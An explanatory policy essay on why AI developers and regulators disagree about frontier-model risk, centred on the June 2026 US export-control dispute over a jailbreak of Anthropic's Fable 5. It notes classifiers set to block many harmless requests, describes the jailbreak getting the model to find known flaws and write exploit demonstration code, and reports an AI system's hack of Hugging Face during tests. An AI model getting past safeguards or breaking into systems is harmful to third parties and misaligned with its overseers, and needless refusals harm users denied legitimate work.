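# Why AI developers and regulators disagree about risk, and whether shared evidence helps

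## What developers and regulators know, and what they have to decide

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, several governments have worried that a frontier model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon, or that it could act on its own in ways its operators did not intend. The companies test for these dangers before they release a model, and public bodies now run their own tests. Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

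The test results rarely make that decision easy. Developers and officials have sometimes wanted opposite actions after seeing much the same results, as in the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. This is partly because a test result leaves other questions to settle before anyone can decide what to do.

### From a test score to a decision

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. It produces only a score on a set of questions, a success rate on practical tasks, or a written account from a red team, a group of testers who deliberately attack the model. A red team might find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. To make a decision based on these results, people have to judge how capable the model really is, then how likely serious harm becomes if they release it, and then whether that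 likelihood is acceptable. They can disagree at any of these steps.

Suppose a model breaks into a simulated company network in 12 of 40 attempts, a success rate of 30%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 18% to 45% (a standard 95% interval). Even readers who accept 30% as the true rate can describe the model's ability quite differently without misreading the score. A reader who pictures a single attempt may call the model unreliable because it fails seven times in ten, while a reader who pictures a patient attacker may note that ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97%.

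A score can also miss serious mistakes made during a task. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of a paper on evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out many steps without a person prompting each one), gave the example of an agent booking a flight in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press report in La Nación. If the tester checks only that the booking exists, the agent passes even if it made a huge mistake along the way.

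Judgments of a model's risk can also depend on whether it was tested with its safeguards on. Developers frequently give government testers a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from the US standards agency. This helps testers find out what the model could do at worst, but customers get the version with the safeguards on. When Meta described its Muse Wonder models in October 2026, it could not rule out that they would reach its high-risk threshold without safeguards, but it judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*. Whether someone goes by the first finding or the second will depend on whether they expect a jailbreak soon or trust the safeguards.

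Developers and governments try to make these decisions less arbitrary by setting thresholds in advance. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. A risk threshold is a limit on the acceptable probability and size of harm. An invented example is a limit of one chance in 10,000 per year of an attack that does a billion dollars of damage. Anyone applying a risk threshold has to estimate the harm when making the decision, whereas a capability threshold relies on an estimate that whoever set it has already made, at least roughly.

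Estimating the expected damage from a model that can help with cyberattacks takes at least four guesses: how many people would try, how often they would get past the safeguards, how often the attack would then work, and how much damage a working attack would do. If an official's guess is only three times the developer's on each of the four, their estimates of the expected damage differ by a factor of 81. They may also be estimating different quantities. A developer may be estimating marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and models already make possible, while the official is counting every attack in which the model plays a part.

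Agreement on wording can hide a gap of this kind. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that officials and six companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent discoveries related to cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Reuters, in The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). One person at the meeting could have put the chance of a serious breach within a year at 1% and another at 15%, and both could have endorsed that statement.

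Finally, developers and regulators may agree on the probability of harm and still disagree about what to do. A company may accept a 1% chance of a serious attack in order to release a useful product, while an official may see the same chance as a reason to wait, because they lose different things if they are wrong.

### Who can test and who can forbid

Public bodies differ in their authority over AI developers. A regulator has legal power over them, while a government testing institute can test models but cannot itself restrict them. The institute has access to a model because the developer agrees to give it, and its influence depends on who listens to its findings.

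The European Commission's AI Office is the clearest case of a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating the model itself, calling on the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fining the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

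The US Commerce Department is also a regulator, chiefly through export controls, but no federal law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model. The federal government can still intervene. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models on national security grounds, according to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. State attorneys general can act too, mostly after an incident. In August 2026 fifteen of them asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its AI system's hack of the company Hugging Face, and wrote that OpenAI may have broken state consumer-protection laws, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026).

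The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart are testing institutes. The American one has had three names. It began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reported that its job was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security. Since the autumn of 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); La Nación gives CAISI as its name "until recently". The latest change presumably follows from President Trump's September directive that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware covered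 in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

CAISI is poorly equipped for this work. It is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two directors left within months of each other in 2026, one after four days, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its research. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where an official attributed the plan to poor coordination with Commerce. By November, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S.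 center for AI safety* (2026), the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings in deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the center prominence and money.

Not all developers want less of this testing. OpenAI asked the administration to put Commerce's specialists at the center of any cybersecurity testing, and has called for more money for the division.

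### What passes between them today

Developers volunteer nearly everything the US federal government learns about a model before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the center since 2024 and have since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The agreements allow evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards, and testing in classified settings. NIST announced that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by that month, some of them on models that remained unreleased. Microsoft made a similar agreement with UK AISI at about the same time, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

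Tom's Hardware wrote in May that every major US frontier developer now took part, but that count left out Meta, which had not signed an agreement. In June the government was still pressing Meta to submit its models, and a company spokesman told reporters that "we hope to sign the agreement soon". The Commerce Department confirmed to Quartz (2026) that the center works through voluntary agreements, so it could not require Meta to sign. Whether Meta has since signed is unclear.

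Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026 and printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second voluntary channel, aimed at cyber capabilities. Agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press, and some officials had compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The final order expressly rules out any authority for mandatory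 licensing or preclearance. The administration completed the testing framework in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, would turn the invitation into a requirement. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explained that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill is in committee.

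In the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary pact, signatories promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. At the December meeting, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the later date. TNOnline's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The accord may well produce useful information about risk, but none of these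 published commitments requires sharing an auditor's findings with the government, and so far the information seems intended for boards of directors.

The EU's AI Act imposes legal obligations on developers, who can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as one way to show compliance. A developer that signs agrees to set criteria in advance for which risks it will accept, and to give the AI Office a report on each covered model, including its evaluations and the reasons for releasing it. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but is still bound by the Act.

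American states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and neither creates a licensing office that must approve a model before release. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury noted that a draft federal law would temporarily override some state AI laws.

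### Missing information, misstatement and sincere disagreement

When a developer calls a model safe enough and a regulator does not, an outsider cannot tell from their statements alone why they disagree.

Developers and regulators may disagree because one side has information the other lacks. The developer knows how it trained the model and which tests it tried and dropped. The government may hold secret intelligence about who would misuse the model, and under the June order it shares its classified assessments with developers only "as appropriate". If missing information is the only cause of the disagreement, disclosure should resolve it.

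One side may also misstate what it believes. A company might privately rate a danger higher than it admits, and an official might exaggerate one to win a concession or a budget. Sharing more documents then helps only if somebody can check them and punish false statements. SB 53 addresses this by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exemption for statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

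That exemption leaves room for a third case, in which both sides have the same information, say what they think, and still disagree. They may interpret a 30% success rate differently, trust the safeguards to different degrees, or agree on the odds but not on which odds are tolerable. A subpoena can't resolve this kind of disagreement, because there is nothing left to hand over. It is also easy to mistake for the other two. A regulator who can't see how an honest person could reach the developer's conclusion will suspect concealment and demand more files, and the developer, who has already handed over everything, will suspect a pretext.

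In practice the cases overlap. People can talk themselves into a convenient view and then hold it sincerely, so misstatement and disagreement are harder to separate than they look in a statute. A rough way to check whether missing information explains a dispute is to give each side the other's evidence and see whether their views converge. In the United States, where the system is voluntary and the testing center no longer publishes, no outsider can run that check, and it is easy to blame every dispute on missing data. Sincere disagreement matters most to whether shared evidence can help. If it is common, better channels of disclosure, and perhaps joint testing, will settle fewer disputes than their advocates expect.

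## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether a jailbreak made a new model too dangerous to leave on the market. Both sides reviewed a research report on the jailbreak and eventually reached a settlement, so the case is about the closest thing on record to a test of whether shared evidence can help a developer and a regulator agree. The test is messy because neither the report nor the government's analysis of it appears to be public, and much of the story comes from anonymous officials and company insiders who contradicted each other.

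### From release to shutdown

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected technology and security firms. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model: Mythos 5, for defensive work by a few trusted partners, and Fable 5, for the general public. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had deliberately set the classifiers to allow only requests that looked very clearly safe, even though this blocked many harmless ones.

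The government had access to the model before the public did. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Sources close to Anthropic have given two accounts of the government's position on the release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that the government had approved it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a weaker claim, that Anthropic had notified officials several times and they had not objected.

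On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that he was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak and written a report on it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with its discussions told Politico that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

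The two sides describe the next day differently. According to the administration, officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Several of them, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the White House had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat.

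At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, a notice that tells one company it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described this use of it as unprecedented. Some export-control experts told Reuters it was unclear whether Commerce had the authority, because customers use AI models remotely and the export regulations do not control remote use.

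The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

### What the government thought the danger was

Lutnick's letter gave one reason, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. This reason does not explain how the jailbreak would help those users, and Anthropic complained that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern".

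The technical claim came mostly from anonymous officials and other insiders, and it varied. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that posed a threat. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported, in its account of the officials' concerns, that the workaround had opened the model's full cyber abilities. The first account might mean that Fable 5 had helped with a few tasks it should have refused, while the second would mean that the safeguards had more or less failed. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, seemed to take something like the second view. Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* quotes him as writing on X that it was "difficult to fathom" how a jailbreak "allowing operability of a cyber weapon" could be anything but serious.

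Another official's reasoning hardly depended on the details of the jailbreak. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), this official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. An administration official also told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. If the models' capabilities were the main worry, almost any credible weakness in the safeguards would have been alarming.

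The White House may also have been worried about China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the White House "didn't raise Chinese access to Mythos" when they discussed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). If both accounts are true, Anthropic was arguing about the jailbreak while some officials were also weighing suspected Chinese access, so evidence about the jailbreak alone would not have settled the dispute.

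Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated. Trust was already poor, partly because of an earlier quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. "It's like they just speak in different languages," another source said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

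It is still unclear who in the government assessed the risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, testified in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Politico's source had mentioned the NSA. CAISI and the NSA may both have looked at the findings, but neither has published an assessment, so outsiders can't compare the government's reasoning with Anthropic's.

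### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic called the dispute a "misunderstanding". In its statement of 12 June, it said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak gets a model to do a specific thing it should refuse, while a universal one opens up a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without any jailbreak. The company argued that if regulators recalled models over findings like this, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

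Anthropic knew more about the evidence than the phrase "verbal evidence" implies. In the same statement, the company said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It had to guess that this was the right document, and it may never have seen what the NSA added. But it already had an opinion about the main piece of evidence, so missing information probably explains less of the dispute than the complaint suggests.

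On 30 June Anthropic reported that it had tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It found that many could, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. All eight models that Anthropic tried on that task, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities".

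Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for someone with the report to repeat. They are good evidence that the marginal risk from the reported technique was low, but weaker evidence about the safeguards. An official could accept all these results and still worry that someone who had got past the classifiers once might do so again and obtain something more harmful.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* made a version of this argument. Anthropic had decided that the model was too risky to release publicly without safeguards, so if people could easily jailbreak those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose the danger the company had been trying to avoid. Anthropic's best reply is that thousands of hours of attacks had failed to produce a universal jailbreak. That is real evidence, but it can't show that nobody will find one, and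 Anthropic itself said someone probably would eventually. The company was counting on monitoring and other layers of defence to limit the damage.

### What outsiders made of the report

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In her view, the researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work, which did not count as getting past the safeguards. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders.

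Moussouris has relevant expertise and had read the document. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Still, Anthropic chose her, and she has long campaigned against export controls that hinder security work. Part of her argument also involves weighing benefits against harms, and someone could agree that defenders need this ability but still think attackers would gain too much from it.

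Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, also said he had seen the research. He reported "some valid findings but no unique capabilities that justify a reaction close to this", which is more measured but still supports Anthropic on the main point. More than 80 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but Moussouris noted that her colleagues hadn't yet read the report. Their letter is better evidence of their regard for the models and distrust of the order than of what Amazon found.

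No outside expert who had read the report seems to have publicly defended the government's reading. That counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, but it would count for more if the government had also been able to pick a reviewer or had published its reasons. On 26 June, two weeks into the dispute, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary by Ben Hayum for the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the severity as contested. It called for CAISI and the NSA to set up a standing process to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models and judge how serious they were before officials decided what to do.

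### The settlement

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. The talks ended that day with the controls still in place, and the administration still believed that some of the guardrails could be disabled, according to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*. Further meetings followed. By the end of that week, President Trump sounded relaxed. When Axios asked whether he saw Anthropic as a national security threat, he said, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe."

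On Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic's foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. The government therefore released the version with fewer safeguards first and held back the one Anthropic had made safer for the public. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could access the model. Export officials use the term "diversion" for the danger that a product reaches someone who was never supposed to have it, and a short list of known customers limits that danger in a way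 that a public launch cannot.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. He based the decision on an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to a Reuters report on DW.

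Anthropic said that by then it had spent two weeks reviewing the report and the evidence with the government and Amazon. It had also trained a new classifier that, by its own figure, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to that technique, not to jailbreaks in general. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this was the damage she had predicted.

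Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had also tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If CAISI had published this finding, it would be the most useful one in the dispute, because it would show government testers and the developer reaching the same judgment. But the claim rests on Anthropic's word. Taken literally, it also leaves unclear why the government needed to shut the model down if its testers thought even the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

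Anthropic's own list of commitments went further than the terms Reuters reported. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, have its staff work alongside the testers, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to help write a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic also began drafting a shared scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

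### Why the cause of the agreement is unclear

The two sides came to agree on what to do, but there is little public sign that they agreed about the original risk. On 30 June Anthropic was still describing the jailbreak as a borderline case involving "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Lutnick never said the first assessment had been wrong, and his phrase "now presented" suggests he thought the risk had fallen.

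Any of the changes could have been enough. Officials may have become less worried after reading Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. They may instead have kept their view of the old safeguards but accepted the new classifier as a fix, or trusted CAISI's testers where they had not trusted the company. The commitments gave the government a say over future models, so they could have mattered even if nobody changed their mind about Fable 5. Other possible explanations have nothing to do with the talks. The government may have finished hardening its own systems, which an official had said could take a few weeks, or tired of the criticism.

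The order of events rules out few explanations for the releases. The new classifier was for Fable 5, so it probably doesn't explain why Lutnick released Mythos 5 on 26 June. Trump's remark came well before either release, but he gave no reason, and nobody has published when CAISI ran its tests or when Anthropic finished the classifier. Ghaffary and Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, that the key was to ease White House concerns about people circumventing the guardrails. That account fits the classifier, the joint review and the CAISI tests equally well. Fox Business said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

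To separate these explanations, researchers would have needed to ask the officials on 12 June how dangerous they thought Fable 5 was, and to ask again after the joint review, the new classifier and the CAISI tests in turn. A similar dispute in which the developer shared its evidence but changed nothing would also help. The case shows that a developer and a regulator can settle a dispute within three weeks while sharing evidence, but not that sharing the evidence settled it.

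### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* gave the model's advanced capabilities as the reason. OpenAI agreed and released the model to a short list of partners on 26 June, the same day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said wider access would come later.

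OpenAI still objected, saying it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". The objection was about who should control a release, and OpenAI could have made it even if it fully agreed with the government's risk assessment. The request was not a legal order, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. Kessler made the implication explicit at his July hearing, when he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

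## Why the same risk estimate leads to different thresholds

Whoever sets a threshold has to judge how much is worth giving up to avoid a given harm, which no evaluation can measure.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Suppose that a restriction, such as a delayed release, costs an amount $C$ and prevents a harm $H$ that would otherwise happen with probability $p$. Without the restriction, the expected loss is $p$ times $H$. The restriction costs $C$ whether or not the harm would have happened. It is therefore worth imposing when

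$$pH > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

The ratio $C/H$ is the threshold. The table applies it to a developer and a regulator who agree that the probability of a serious attack is 2%. All the numbers are invented.

| | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the restriction ($C$) | $200 million in lost sales | $100 million in social cost |
| Harm counted ($H$) | $2 billion | $50 billion |
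| Threshold ($C/H$) | 10% | 0.2% |
| Expected harm at 2% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Decision at 2% | Release | Restrict |

The two disagree because they count different losses, not because either is biased. Both apply the same rule to the same probability. They would disagree at any shared probability between 0.2% and 10%, so a new test that moved both of them from 2% to 5%, or down to 0.5%, would not resolve their disagreement.

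The rule assumes that the restriction prevents the harm completely. If the restriction only halved the probability of harm, both thresholds would double. The rule also gives a dollar of expected harm the same weight as a dollar of cost, whereas some regulators deliberately give harm more weight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a principle from British safety law under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If "grossly" meant ten times the benefit, the threshold would fall to a tenth of $C/H$.

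### Why the two sides count different losses

Limited liability could be one reason the developer in the example bears only $2 billion of a $50 billion harm. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a company worth $2 billion has at most $2 billion at stake, however much damage its model does. This cap matters less for a company worth hundreds of billions, but the victims of a cyberattack would still have to trace it to a particular model and persuade a court that the developer should pay for what a criminal did with it. A developer may therefore reasonably expect to pay only a small part of the damage.

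If the law made the developer pay the full $50 billion, its threshold would drop from 10% to 0.4%. With a risk estimate of 2%, it would then hold the model back too, even though it had learned nothing new about the model.

The regulator can also miscalculate. It counts a lower cost of delay than the developer does because some customers would buy from a competitor, which hurts the developer but not society as a whole. But it may leave out much of the benefit users lose, such as security teams' use of the model to find and fix flaws. A lower threshold therefore doesn't necessarily serve the public better. If the true social cost of the delay were $5 billion, the regulator's threshold would be 10%, the same as the developer's.

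OpenAI has argued that broad release has safety benefits. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that spreading power broadly lets more people help build "resilience". They compared this to making cars safer with better roads and seat belts instead of stopping people from driving. If they are right, a restriction also causes some loss of safety, which $C$ should include.

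California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the tests in which its agents hacked Hugging Face. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It also wants civil penalties and any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, which would make careless testing more expensive for the company. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

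Developers and governments also disagree about how bad an outcome must be for a threshold to cover it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. An attack that destroyed $20 billion of property would be a catastrophe under the statute but fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

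### Marginal or absolute risk

Strictly, the $C/H$ rule should count only the probability of harm that the restriction would remove. If criminals can get the same help from another model, withholding this one removes very little of that probability. This is the best argument for judging a model by its marginal risk, and Anthropic relied on it in the dispute over Fable 5.

Marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including what people can do unaided, the models available in some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's current one. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, while one based on a competitor's latest model changes with each release.

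Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, the safety policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they considered marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

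This is reasonable if the company can judge its competitor's model accurately, but it often lacks the information to do so. Some harms also grow with the number of people using weakly protected models, so a second careless developer makes things worse. Small increases add up. If each of ten releases raised the risk by half a percentage point over the one before, the total would rise by five points without anyone deciding to accept that much. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade its regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

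Part of the disagreement over baselines comes from what each side controls. Suppose there are five equally capable models on the market and a 2% yearly chance of a serious attack. If one developer withdraws its model, attackers switch to another and the chance stays close to 2%, but if all five disappear, it might fall to 0.5%. The developer may say that withdrawing its model would achieve almost nothing, and a regulator with power over all five may say that restricting them would remove most of the risk, and both are right. The regulator's argument is much weaker if the regulator acts against only one company, or if one of the five is a foreign model that anyone can download.

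### Who has to prove the danger

Often nobody can tell whether a model has a dangerous capability. Suppose testers put the chance at 30%. A policy that requires safeguards unless someone can rule out the capability would require them here, but a policy that requires them only after someone has shown the capability exists would not. People who agree on the 30% can still disagree about which policy to follow.

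OpenAI followed the first policy when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It said in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level of cyber capability, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's sets of cyber tests, but OpenAI considers passing them necessary, not sufficient, for that level.

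OpenAI used the same reasoning in August for Astra, a more powerful model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Acting on an unproven danger makes sense when the burden of the precaution is small compared with the harm, as the $C/H$ rule implies. It is harder to justify as that burden grows. Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in cyber requires better security and safeguards, while a Critical rating calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate protections. A developer has much more reason to ask for proof when it faces a halt than when it only has to improve its security and safeguards.

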